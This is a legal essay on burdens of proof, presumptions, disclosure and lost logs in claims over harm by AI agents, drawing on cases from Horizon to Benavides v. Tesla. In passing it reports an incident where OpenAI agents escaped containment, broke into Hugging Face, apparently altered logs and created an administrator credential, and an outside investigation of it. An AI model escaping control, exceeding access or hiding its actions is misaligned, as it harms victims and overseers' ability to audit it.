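These cases are useful for some agent incidents. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Anat Lior gives the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light. A court can reasonably infer fault from that without examining the software. *Ybarra* could help someone who knows that an agent harmed her but can't tell whether the deployer or the provider was to blame. In the same article, another law professor, Ryan Calo, says that courts are unlikely under current law to hold AI makers liable without fault, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Claimants would then have to prove carelessness, which makes these inferences more valuable.

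But *res ipsa loquitur* helps to explain a known harm. The passer-by in Liverpool knew that a barrel had hit him, while the customer doesn't know whether there was any harm. In July 2026, a court could have inferred from the break-in at Hugging Face that something was wrong with OpenAI's containment, but not that the agents had read a sixth dataset besides the five that Hugging Face knew about.

*Presumptions of AI Malfunction* (Hiller and Sewell, 2025) proposes a rebuttable presumption that would put the duty to explain on whoever is best able to do so. It would apply to advanced, opaque AI systems that make consequential decisions about individuals, such as whether to hire them. The presumption might well help a rejected job applicant, but it would do little for Services Australia, because the agent in its portal wasn't making decisions about anyone.

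### The presumption that computers work

English criminal courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. This presumption tends to favour the party with the records.

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to require anyone relying on computer evidence to show that nobody had used the computer improperly and that it had been working properly, or that any faults had not affected the output. Baroness Chakrabarti explained this rule in the House of Lords in February 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). According to the Law Gazette, the Post Office was among those who wanted the rule changed, because prosecutions could fail on technicalities. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997, and the repeal took effect in 2000.

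By then the Post Office was introducing Horizon, an accounting system for its branches. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office often prosecuted the subpostmaster who ran the branch. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud or false accounting based on Horizon's figures. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled in the civil case *Bates v. Post Office* that Horizon had contained faults that could create false shortfalls, and that its original version was not remotely robust.

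Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* describes the threshold for challenging the presumption as low in principle. After a successful challenge, the prosecution has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the computer evidence is reliable. But a subpostmaster needed some evidence of a fault to challenge the presumption successfully, and the Post Office and Fujitsu, the company that built Horizon, held the records of its faults. An expert paper, *Briefing presumption that computers are reliable*, says the challenge is often insurmountable, particularly when a large institution runs the system.

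The prosecution had the burden of persuasion throughout and had to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, but hundreds of innocent people were still convicted. They were hurt by a small burden of production on a point where they had no evidence to offer.

Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* lists further obstacles to a challenge: reluctance to disclose evidence fully, prohibitive costs and a lack of technical knowledge, including among judges. Poor disclosure is especially damaging under a presumption, because a defendant who has to point to a fault depends on the other side to reveal it. The UK government's press release *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* says that Horizon showed the presumption to be flawed.

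It is unclear how much section 69 would have helped, though, because the difficulty of meeting a burden of production depends on what evidence the courts accept. In *R v. Shephard*, a shoplifting case from 1993, the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that the shop's computer had been working. The Post Office could presumably have found someone to say the same about Horizon.

Claims over AI agents will mostly be civil, and the position in civil cases is less clear. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) writes that after Parliament repealed the civil version of the old rule in 1995, no equivalent presumption replaced it. Yet Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, recalls the presumption coming up in closing speeches in *Job v. Halifax*, a civil case in which he represented a bank customer. If a court assumes that a deployer's logs are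 accurate, a customer who suspects that the agent changed them will need evidence that it did. After the Hugging Face intrusion, investigators needed access to OpenAI's records to measure how often agents had changed logs.

Reform has been slow. The UK government asked for views in January 2025 in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*. In February 2026 Chakrabarti proposed bringing back section 69, then withdrew the proposal. In March she proposed a milder version, under which a court could admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, nobody reasonably could, or the court was satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew this too, after the minister indicated a preference for changing the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run cases.

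According to Parallel Parliament's record of the March debate, Lord Arbuthnot read from a letter in which the minister wrote that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and that Germany and India have strict requirements of their own. Arbuthnot said that criminal courts in those countries were still functioning. Parallel Parliament also records Baroness Kidron asking how anyone could contest a computer's output without proper access to the system that produced it. New rules on admissibility would not by themselves solve this problem.

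The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee was more worried about cost. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) mention "potentially severe consequences" if someone had to prove in every case that a computer had worked correctly. This is a fair concern, since so many prosecutions now involve a phone or a database. The committee approved draft changes for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debates. The committee's next amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), are dated 29 June and contain nothing on computer evidence, so they left the presumption in place.

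By contrast, the proposed US Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would require whoever offers AI output as evidence to show that it rests on sufficient data and reliable methods, according to the National Law Review. The proposal was before the judges' advisory committee again in May 2026 (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). Such a rule might matter to a deployer that wanted to rely on a search like Anthropic's, in which Claude reviewed millions of transcripts.

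### What moving the burden would change

If a legislature reversed the burden of persuasion but kept the ordinary civil standard, the deployer would have to show that its agent more likely than not left the file alone. The customer with an 18% chance, who loses under the present rule because 18% is below 50%, would still lose because the deployer could point to the other 82%.

The table shows who wins in four of the earlier examples. In the first three, the chance that the agent had opened the file was 30% before anyone checked a log. In the fourth, there was a 2% chance that a limit on the agent had failed.

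| Evidence | Chance the agent opened the file | Customer must prove it did (over 50%) | Deployer must prove it did not (over 50%) | Deployer must prove it did not (over 90%) | Deployer must prove it did not (over 99%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No log | 30% | Deployer wins | Deployer wins | Customer wins | Customer wins |
| Log that catches half of openings | 18% | Deployer wins | Deployer wins | Customer wins | Customer wins |
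| Log that catches nine in ten | 4% | Deployer wins | Deployer wins | Deployer wins | Customer wins |
| Tested limit, no log | 0.6% | Deployer wins | Deployer wins | Deployer wins | Deployer wins |

Reversing the burden at the 50% standard doesn't change the outcome in any row, and even the deployer that kept no log wins. If the standard rises to 90%, the deployer needs a good log or a working limit to win. At 99%, a good log is no longer enough, and the deployer needs a working limit.

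Under a "more likely than not" standard, reversing the burden of proof strictly matters only when the odds are exactly even. Real judges are less precise. Suppose a judge can't decide whenever the probability that the agent opened a file is between 45% and 55%. If the log catches half of all openings and has no entry for the file, the probability falls in that range only if it was between about 62% and 71% before anyone looked at the log. The reversal would then matter only if there were strong reasons to suspect the agent and the lack of a log entry offset most of them.

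O'Connor and Breyer both thought that evenly balanced cases were rare. They may be more common when the case involves an AI agent, because the evidence can be thin. Nobody knows for certain that the starting figure was 30%, and a judge with no log and two competing guesses might reasonably say that she can't tell which is right. The burden of persuasion would then decide the result. But the evidence would seldom be evenly balanced if the deployer had even a moderately good log.

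The higher standards can lead to more wrong decisions. In the example with a thousand files, 850 had no log entry, and the agent had opened 150 of those. If all 850 owners sue and each has to meet the civil standard, all of them lose, including the 150 with a good claim. If the deployer instead has to meet a 90% standard, all of them win, including 700 whose files the agent never opened. The civil standard leads to fewer mistakes, but all of them harm owners whose files the agent opened.

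A burden of production can avoid some of this, because it doesn't depend on the odds. A court could require the deployer to produce a list of the agent's permissions, credentials and network routes, its logs, and some evidence of how complete the logs are. The deployer would lose if it produced none of this, even if there was only a 30% chance that its agent opened the file. If it produced everything, the court could make a better estimate of that chance, which might turn out to be 4% or 80%, using evidence that the customer could not have brought herself.

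Under the rule at issue, the deployer of an AI agent must show that the agent could not have taken a harmful action, or else answer for that action. This moves the burden of proof and also changes the fact in dispute, from whether the agent opened a file to whether it could have. If the agent's credential gave it access to all 40,000 customer records, the deployer can't show that any particular record was out of reach, however unlikely it is that the agent read it. A strict version of the rule would treat the company as if its agent had read all 40,000, even if the company's own database had counted 14 reads. A milder version would also accept strong evidence that the agent did not read a record, but it would need a standard for how strong that evidence must be.

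## Access to the evidence

A customer who suspects that an agent opened her file can't see the deployer's records. A right of access would let her see them, but they may still be incomplete.

Access to the evidence is sometimes enough. If the deployer has to produce the agent's permissions, and they show that the agent could not open her file, she has her answer, whoever had the burden of proof. But if the agent could open it, and the log missed half of what the agent opened, she is left with the 18% from the earlier example. She and the deployer then have the same information, but neither knows whether the agent opened the file.

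A right of access can substitute for shifting the burden of proof only if the evidence exists and the party who bears the burden can get all of it. The parents in *Schaffer v. Weast* could see every school record on their child, but the records of an incident involving an AI agent are rarely in one place.

### Who holds which records

| Holder | Typical records | What they help to establish |
|---|---|---|
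| Provider | What the model read and wrote, including its reasoning | What the agent was trying to do and which actions it requested |
| Deployer | Permissions, credentials, tool calls, logs of its own systems | What the agent could reach and what it did there |
| Hosting and network companies | Connections, activity on rented machines, stored files | Where the agent went and where it sent data |
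| Person or organisation affected | Logs of its own systems, the present state of its files | What reached those systems and what changed |

Who holds which evidence depends on the arrangement. If a deployer runs a downloadable model on its own machines, only the deployer has the evidence in the first two rows, and the provider may have nothing. If the agent runs on the provider's platform, the provider may have the tool calls as well. A person affected by the agent usually can't tell from outside which arrangement applies.

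Investigators also have to match the different records with each other. The transcripts that OpenAI gave to METR had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said that it could not reconstruct these with the time and computing power available, so the investigators had to estimate them. Without times for individual actions, it is hard to match an action in a transcript with an entry in a victim's log. Some agents had also passed files to each other through an outside service, so part of the record was on systems that OpenAI didn't run.

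A victim with good logs can contribute a lot of evidence. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that Hugging Face's report contained code and evidence from its own systems, while OpenAI's was almost entirely text. But Hugging Face is a technology company with a security team, and a patient whose hospital uses a booking agent has no logs.

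### The EU's new product liability rules

Europe's main new right to evidence comes from the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not careless, and it treats software as a product. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still governs older ones.

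An agent already on sale may still come under the new rules later. According to the law's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law), a software update that substantially changes a product counts as a new release (Council of the European Union, 2024).

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law, and some may miss the deadline. In a country that is late, a claimant generally cannot rely on the Directive itself against a private company, so for a while her rights may depend on where she sues.

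Suppose an agent that organises a woman's personal files deletes her family photographs, and she sues the company that made it. Under Article 9, she must first present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The court must then require the company to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and tell the company to present technical material in a form that is easy to understand.

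According to the recitals, disclosure can also include documents that the defendant has to create by compiling or classifying evidence it already has. After an agent incident, a court could presumably order the company to list the permissions, credentials and network routes the agent had at the time, even if nobody had written such a list before.

Article 10 leaves the claimant with the burden of proving that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. Five presumptions can help her meet that burden.

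| What the court needs to find | What it then presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary or foreseeable use | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
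| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The product was defective, or the defect caused the damage, or both |

The defendant can rebut all of these. The Directive does not specify how convincing the rebuttal must be, so national courts may have to settle the question that divided Thayer and Morgan.

The presumption for excessive difficulty seems the most useful for AI. The recitals give the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system, and she doesn't have to explain them to show that proof is difficult. She still has to show that a defect or causal link is likely. The Council of the European Union text describes this as a way to help claimants without reversing the burden of proof. Having to show only that something is "likely" helps claimants in countries where courts normally demand a high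 degree of probability, but it may change little where anything above 50% is already enough.

None of the five presumptions covers the damage itself, so the claimant must still prove it. The woman with the deleted photographs can see that they are gone, but someone who doesn't know whether an agent touched her data can't identify any damage, and may have too little evidence to make a claim plausible and obtain disclosure.

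### Why most deployers fall outside them

Even if the customer proved that an agent had read her file, she would not usually have a claim under the European Union Directive. The Directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the owner used it only for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that the owner did not use for work. Copying a file neither destroys nor corrupts it. She would have to turn to data protection law, which the Directive leaves in place.

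A financial loss counts only if it results from one of these kinds of damage. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts this with the terms of the American bank JPMorgan, which make the customer bear losses caused by its AI agent. Only individuals have a right to compensation, so Hugging Face could not have claimed for the machines it rebuilt.

The Directive also has a limited list of defendants. The main one is the manufacturer, but importers and some other sellers can be liable if the manufacturer is abroad or impossible to identify. A hospital that rents a booking agent is not on the list. It would become a manufacturer if it built the agent, presented itself as the maker by putting its name on it, or substantially modified it and then put it into service.

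Giving the agent broad permissions would probably not count as a substantial modification. A change counts only if the manufacturer's original risk assessment did not foresee it, and a provider that sells agents will normally foresee that customers will connect them to databases. The deployer's most important decision about what the agent can reach therefore usually does not bring the deployer under the Directive.

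A patient who suffers covered damage can sue the provider instead. The provider can't reduce what it owes her by pointing out that the hospital was careless too. But Article 9 only applies to evidence that the defendant has, and the recitals leave disclosure by third parties to national law. The provider might have to produce the agent's transcript while the hospital withheld the agent's permissions, which are more useful for establishing what the agent could have done.

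OpenAI was in a different position in July because it had built the agents it was running. The Directive's definition of a manufacturer includes companies that develop products for their own use. However, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service (first used it in the EU in the course of business). A company that tests an unreleased model on American machines would probably have a good defence, even if the agent harmed someone in Europe.

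### The directive that would have included deployers

The European Commission had planned a companion law that would have applied to deployers. It proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law, according to Stanciuc’s *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026).

Under the proposal, which covered fault-based claims, a court could have ordered the provider or deployer of a high-risk AI system to preserve and disclose evidence about it. A person could have sought a disclosure order before deciding whether to sue, if the company had refused her request for the evidence. During a lawsuit, she could also have obtained evidence from a company she was not suing, if she had first made a proportionate effort to get it from the defendant. This would have helped the patient whose provider had the transcript and whose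 hospital had the permissions. If a defendant ignored a disclosure order, the court would have presumed, subject to rebuttal, that it had breached the duty the evidence concerned.

A court could also have presumed a causal link between a deployer's carelessness and an AI system's behaviour if, for example, the deployer had ignored the instructions for use and this had probably influenced what the system did. The claimant would still have had to show that what the system did, or failed to do, had caused her damage. The presumption would not have established that the agent opened a particular file.

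The proposal would therefore have helped people affected by agents mainly by giving them access to evidence, and only for systems that EU law classes as high-risk. It would have made little difference to a customer if the log was incomplete.

The European Parliament debated reviving the idea on 22 October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist member, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wanted a liability law that also covers the testing and development of AI, which would close the gap for unreleased models. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. For *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed another Socialist member, Brando Benifei, about how hard it is to assign responsibility when several companies build, supply and use the same system.

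### Logs that the AI Act does not yet require

Kokalari's rulebook, the AI Act, does require record-keeping. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness*, a guide to agent logs as evidence, notes that these duties will start later than 2 August 2026, the date many lawyers expected. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as screening job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. A system already in use on the relevant date will generally be covered only if its design changes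 significantly afterwards, but existing systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

The delay also weakens the Product Liability Directive. Under its recitals, a product that lacks a legally required means of logging breaks a safety requirement, so a court should presume that it was defective. The AI Act's logging requirement does not apply until December 2027, so until then a failure to meet it cannot trigger that presumption.

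What a good log should contain is also unsettled. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that European standards bodies had by then published only one of the standards meant to support the high-risk rules, which covers quality management. A separate international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, reached its final ballot in August.

Many agents will never come under these duties. A support agent that answers billing questions is probably not high-risk, and neither is an agent that researches medical spending from public statistics.

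Six months is also short compared with the time a claimant has to sue. Under the European Union Directive, she has three years from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and whom to hold liable. A deployer may lawfully have deleted its logs before she sues. Services Australia heard from OpenAI well within six months, but Anthropic's January incident went unnoticed until at least late July.

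### Discovery in the United States

American claimants have a much broader right to evidence. In discovery, the pretrial stage of a civil lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents and data from the other and question witnesses under oath. Each side can also subpoena outsiders, such as a hosting company. A claimant can therefore seek records from the provider, the deployer and the host in a single case, which Article 9 doesn't let her do.

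She first has to file a lawsuit that survives a motion to dismiss, which means alleging facts that make it plausible that the defendant wronged her. She may manage this if the deployer has admitted that an agent went through its customer database, but she may not if she knows only that the deployer had an incident. She can't yet demand the records that would strengthen her claim.

Requests also have to be proportionate. The judge considers, among other things, how much money is at stake, which side has better access to the information, and whether the search is worth its cost. A judge is unlikely to order a review as expensive as METR's for a claim worth a few thousand dollars, unless thousands of customers sue together.

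ComplexDiscovery puts up for debate the claim that proportionality "protects the party with the worse records". The risk is real, because messier logs cost more to search, which makes it easier for a company to argue that the search would be excessive. The guide also raises the problem of logs held by a vendor. A deployer has to produce what it controls, but it may dispute whether it controls what its provider stores. The Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law, limits what claimants can get directly from the operator of a service.

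A claimant also depends on the other side to search properly for evidence. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, switched on. He bent down to look for his phone, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

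The lawsuit, *Benavides v. Tesla*, became partly a dispute about data. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that the car had sent a recording of the crash to Tesla's servers within minutes and then deleted its own copy. Tesla said for years that it did not have the data. The claimants hired a hacker, who recovered evidence of the recording from the car's computer, and Tesla then found the recording on its servers. The company blamed mistakes and denied hiding anything on purpose.

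In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports awards of $42.6 million in compensation, divided between Benavides' estate and Angulo, and $200 million in punitive damages. The jurors heard about the missing data, but it isn't clear from the verdict how much weight they gave it.

Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to reverse the verdict, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group that filed a brief supporting Tesla, lists the appeal as pending in *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026).

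The claimants could challenge Tesla's answer because they had a second source, the computer in the wrecked car. Hugging Face had a similar source in the agent logs it recovered from an outside computing environment. Most people whose data an agent may have read have no such source to examine. If the deployer says it has searched and found nothing more, they will have trouble showing otherwise.

### Access by consent

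After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI invited researchers in without anyone having to sue. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research were on site within two weeks of Hugging Face's announcement, whereas Benavides' family had waited more than six years for a verdict. But a company that invites researchers in also sets the terms of their access.

OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides then agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI asked for the one about whether the design of the security test had contributed. METR lists what the agreement excluded, including how well the safeguards had worked, how good OpenAI's own investigation was, and the extent of the security compromise. Third parties would most want to know the last of these. The end date also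 excluded later events inside OpenAI, such as the agents' creation of a new administrator credential on 19 July.

The original plan was for two days on site. During the first visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They wrote in their drafts that the data was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back twice. By the third visit, it had provided a much larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the shared message board.

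The investigators could ask for more data, but they could not search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves or run the research model behind about 95% of the agents. They estimate that their final set covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board between 7 and 13 July, which is plenty for studying how the agents worked together but not enough to rule out that one of them copied a particular file.

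OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the terms. The private version contained more than a hundred verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the published one, so the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise in the report. Readers can't check this, but the investigators knew what was missing and could have refused to sign the statement.

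METR acknowledges another pressure in a footnote to the report. The investigators knew that their work might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. METR also says it depends on good working relationships with companies. The investigators still stand by their substantive conclusions.

Critics of voluntary disclosure can point to its gaps. Forlini observes that OpenAI's own report omitted the specific prompt it had given the agents, and that the company did not answer a question about it. METR's investigators had not seen that report before publication and did not check its claims. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026), a law professor, proposes giving supervisory authorities and independent evaluators enforceable access to evidence. This is mainly so that someone can decide when to halt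 a dangerous system, but the same evidence would help establish afterwards what the system had done.

The investigators argue that the arrangement worked better than its terms suggest. OpenAI was forthcoming, handed over more than a thousand transcripts that it said were unredacted, and responded to criticism by providing more data. METR took no payment, although it accepted free computing credits. The investigators also believe that bringing in outsiders this early sets a good precedent. They have a point, since a regulator with formal powers might well have arrived later and understood less.

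Still, METR and Redwood had no right to insist on a question that OpenAI didn't want to include, and neither did the people whose systems the agents had entered. Putting the burden of proof on the deployer could change what it wants to find out. If OpenAI had been liable for every harmful action it could not rule out, it would have had a strong reason to include the extent of the compromise among the questions and have someone independent examine it.

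## Records that were lost or never made

An independent examiner can only examine records that exist. A deployer may have destroyed its logs to hide something, lost them by accident, routinely deleted them after 30 days, or never made any. The customer is left without evidence in every case, but the law treats the deployer very differently in each.

### The chimney sweep's jewel

In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop to learn what it was. The apprentice pretended to weigh it, took out the stones, and told his master that it came to three halfpence. The boy refused the money and asked for his jewel back. The apprentice returned the socket without the stones, and the boy sued.

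Only the goldsmith could show what the stones were worth. Chief Justice Pratt told the jury that unless the goldsmith produced the jewel and showed that it was not "of the finest water", they should presume the strongest against him and award the value of the best jewels. The jury followed this instruction. Lawyers link *Armory v Delamirie* with the maxim that courts presume everything against a spoliator, someone who destroys or withholds evidence. They call a conclusion that a court draws against a party for this reason an adverse inference.

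The presumption in the boy's case was narrower than the maxim. He had already proved that the shop took his stones, so the presumption settled only their value. The socket also limited the value the court could presume, because jewellers testified about the finest stone that would fit it. A bound on an agent would similarly limit what a court could presume the agent did.

A customer who can prove that an agent copied her file, but not how much of it, is in much the same position as the boy. A customer who doesn't know whether the agent opened her file wants the court to go further and presume that it did, as if the boy had asked it to presume that there was a jewel.

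### What a destroyed log tells a court

Suppose there is a 30% chance that an agent opened a customer's file, and a complete log would show whether it did. The deployer reads the log first. If the log shows that the agent opened the file, there is a 60% chance that the deployer destroys the log. If it shows that the agent didn't, there is still a 10% chance that the deployer destroys it, perhaps because it shows something else embarrassing.

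The chance that the agent opened the file and the deployer destroyed the log is 0.3 × 0.6, or 18%. The chance that the agent did not open the file and the deployer destroyed the log is 0.7 × 0.1, or 7%. Once the court learns that the deployer destroyed the log, the chance that the agent opened the file is 18 / (18 + 7), or 72%.

If a disk failure destroyed the log, the chance stays at 30%, because disks fail regardless of what is on them. Carelessness is usually more like a disk failure than a cover-up. A court might still want to penalise a careless deployer, but it would need a different reason, such as fairness to the customer or encouraging deployers to take more care.

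### What Rule 37(e) requires

In American federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs lost electronic evidence. The Federal Judicial Center's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2015) lists the three findings a court must make before it can act: the party should have preserved the information in anticipation of litigation, it failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and further discovery cannot restore or replace the information.

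If the loss has harmed the other side's case, the court can then order measures to cure the harm, but no more than necessary. For example, it can let the jury hear evidence about the missing log. The court must find that the party intended to deprive the other side of the information in the lawsuit before it can draw an adverse inference (a presumption that the information was unfavourable), tell the jury to do so, or decide the case against that party.

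Courts used to be stricter with careless parties. *Residential Funding v. DeGeorge*, a 2002 appeal court decision, allowed an adverse inference for negligence, but the committee behind the 2015 rule explicitly rejected that decision, according to the National Law Review. The committee reasoned that information lost through negligence could have favoured either side, as with the failed disk. A federal judge also cannot avoid the intent requirement by relying on state law or the court's inherent powers, according to *Amended Rule 37(e)*, an article in *Judicature*.

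The old Rule 37(e) generally ruled out sanctions for records lost through the "routine, good faith operation" of a computer system. e-Discovery Team's *Rule 37(e)* shows that wording struck out beside the new text. But the drafters' comments in *Notes on 2006 amendments to FRCP 37(f) (now 37(e))* explain that a party may not leave routine deletion running in order to destroy something it has to keep. A party that expects a lawsuit may have to suspend deletion, which lawyers call a litigation hold.

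The result depends heavily on timing:

| What happened to the log | Before the deployer could foresee a lawsuit | After it could foresee one |
|---|---|---|
| The deployer destroyed it to keep it out of court | Rarely arises, since this motive implies that the deployer expected a lawsuit | The court may presume that the log was unfavourable |
| The deployer lost it through carelessness | No remedy under the rule | The court may cure the harm, but may not presume anything about the contents |
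| A routine policy deleted it | No remedy under the rule | The same as carelessness, or as deliberate destruction if the deployer left the policy running for that purpose |
| Nobody recorded anything | No remedy under the rule | No remedy under the rule |

The last row follows from the wording of Rule 37(e), which covers information that a party has lost, not logs that never existed. The rule also creates no duty to preserve information. It relies on the common-law duty, which generally begins when a lawsuit is reasonably foreseeable. If a deployer switched off an agent's logging in January and the agent misbehaved in June, the rule would not apply to the missing logs.

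According to *Rule 37(e)*, another *Judicature* article, a party that ignores a separate legal duty to keep records may face a finding of intent if it knew about the duty and usually complied. If the duty exists to protect people like the claimant, the court may also conclude that her lawsuit was foreseeable. Both points still concern records that someone made but failed to keep.

### When the employer kept no time records

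American wage law also applies to cases where nobody made the records. The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 requires employers to record their workers' hours. At a pottery in Mount Clemens, Michigan, workers claimed pay for time spent walking to their benches and getting ready after they clocked in. The company's records did not show how long this took.

In *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery* (1946), the Supreme Court held that a worker must prove that he did work he was not properly paid for, and offer enough evidence for a reasonable estimate of how much. The employer then has to produce evidence of the precise amount or show that the estimate is unreasonable. If it can do neither, the court can award damages based on the estimate, and an employer that failed to keep the required records cannot object that the figure is approximate.

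Congress largely abolished claims for walking time a year later, but the rule about missing records survived. In *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), workers at an Iowa pork plant wanted pay for the time they spent putting on and taking off protective gear, which Tyson had not recorded. Their expert made 744 video observations and calculated averages of 18 minutes a day in some departments and about 21 in another. The Supreme Court upheld an award of about $2.9 million that relied on those averages.

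Similarly, if an agent's deployer kept no log, a customer's expert could estimate how many records the agent opened by running it on the same task a few hundred times with the same permissions. The deployer could answer with better evidence, such as the database's own count. The expert would need access to the model, and the estimate would be rougher than the one in Tyson because an agent may misbehave in one run out of thousands.

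However, the estimate would only give the number of records the agent opened, so a customer would still not know whether it had opened hers. The pottery workers, by contrast, knew that they had walked to their benches.

### When the doctor wrote nothing down

German medical law goes further by presuming a fact that the patient may have no other way to prove. Under section 630h of the German Civil Code, which took effect in 2013 and mostly codified earlier case law, a court presumes that a doctor who failed to record a medically necessary and important step did not take it. The same applies if the record disappeared before the end of the retention period, normally ten years after treatment. The reason for the gap makes no difference. To rebut the presumption, the doctor has to prove that the step took place, so the burden of persuasion shifts to the doctor, as Morgan wanted.

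Presuming that unrecorded actions did not happen works well in medicine because the missing record usually concerns something the doctor should have done. If there is no note of a blood test, it is reasonable to suppose that nobody did one. The same presumption would favour the deployer of an AI agent, because the missing record usually concerns something the agent should not have done.

The German rule therefore fits the deployer's precautions better than the agent's actions. If a deployer has no record of testing the agent's limits or revoking an old credential, a court could presume that it did neither. That presumption would weaken any claim that the agent "could not have" opened the file, but the court would not be assuming that the agent opened it.

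In 2021 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that an electronic patient record does not count as evidence that a recorded step took place if the software does not show later changes. The court did not require proof that anyone had altered the record. The same reasoning would apply to a log that an agent could edit, so the customer would not have to show that the agent had edited it.

Section 630h also presumes an error if a patient is injured by a risk that the provider could fully control. Typical examples are faulty equipment, unsterile instruments and the way staff position a patient on the operating table. The presumption does not cover every bad outcome, because the human body is too unpredictable.

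An agent's behaviour is unpredictable too, but a deployer has much more control over the credentials it hands out and the network routes it leaves open. If an agent got into a system through a route the deployer had meant to block, a court could fairly presume that the deployer had made a mistake. OpenAI's agents escaped through flaws nobody had known about, so OpenAI would have a decent argument that it could not fully control them. In any event, the patient has to show an injury first.

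### Should losing evidence be a harm in itself?

In *Tort Liability under Uncertainty* (2001), the law professors Ariel Porat and Alex Stein propose more generally that the law should provide a remedy when someone wrongfully makes it harder for another person to prove a claim, a harm they call "evidential damage."

Porat and Stein's idea offers an explanation for *Summers v. Tice*, a California case from 1948. Two hunters carelessly fired at the same time, and a shotgun pellet hit a third man in the eye. The injured man could not prove whose pellet it was. The court held both hunters liable unless one could clear himself. On Porat and Stein's account, even the hunter who missed did some damage, because his careless shot made it impossible to identify the one that hit.

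A court could respond to evidential damage by shifting the burden of persuasion or by awarding money for the lost evidence. In the earlier example, a log recorded half of an agent's openings and had no entry for 850 files, 150 of which the agent had opened. Suppose each opening cost the file's owner $1,000, and carelessness caused the gaps in the log. A complete log would have let 150 of the 850 owners prove their claims, so the missing evidence was worth about $176 to each owner.

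If all 850 owners receive $176, the deployer pays about $150,000, which equals the harm its agent did to this group. But more than four fifths of the money goes to owners who lost nothing, and the 150 who lost something receive less than a fifth of what they are owed.

The California Supreme Court rejected a related idea in *Cedars-Sinai Medical Center v. Superior Court* (1998). A child injured at birth had sued a hospital, which could not find some of the records, including strips from the fetal heart monitor. The child's lawyers claimed that the hospital had destroyed them on purpose and tried to sue separately for that. The court refused to allow the separate claim because it thought that existing sanctions were usually enough, that nobody could know what the lost evidence would have shown, and that people might start keeping worthless records indefinitely to protect themselves.

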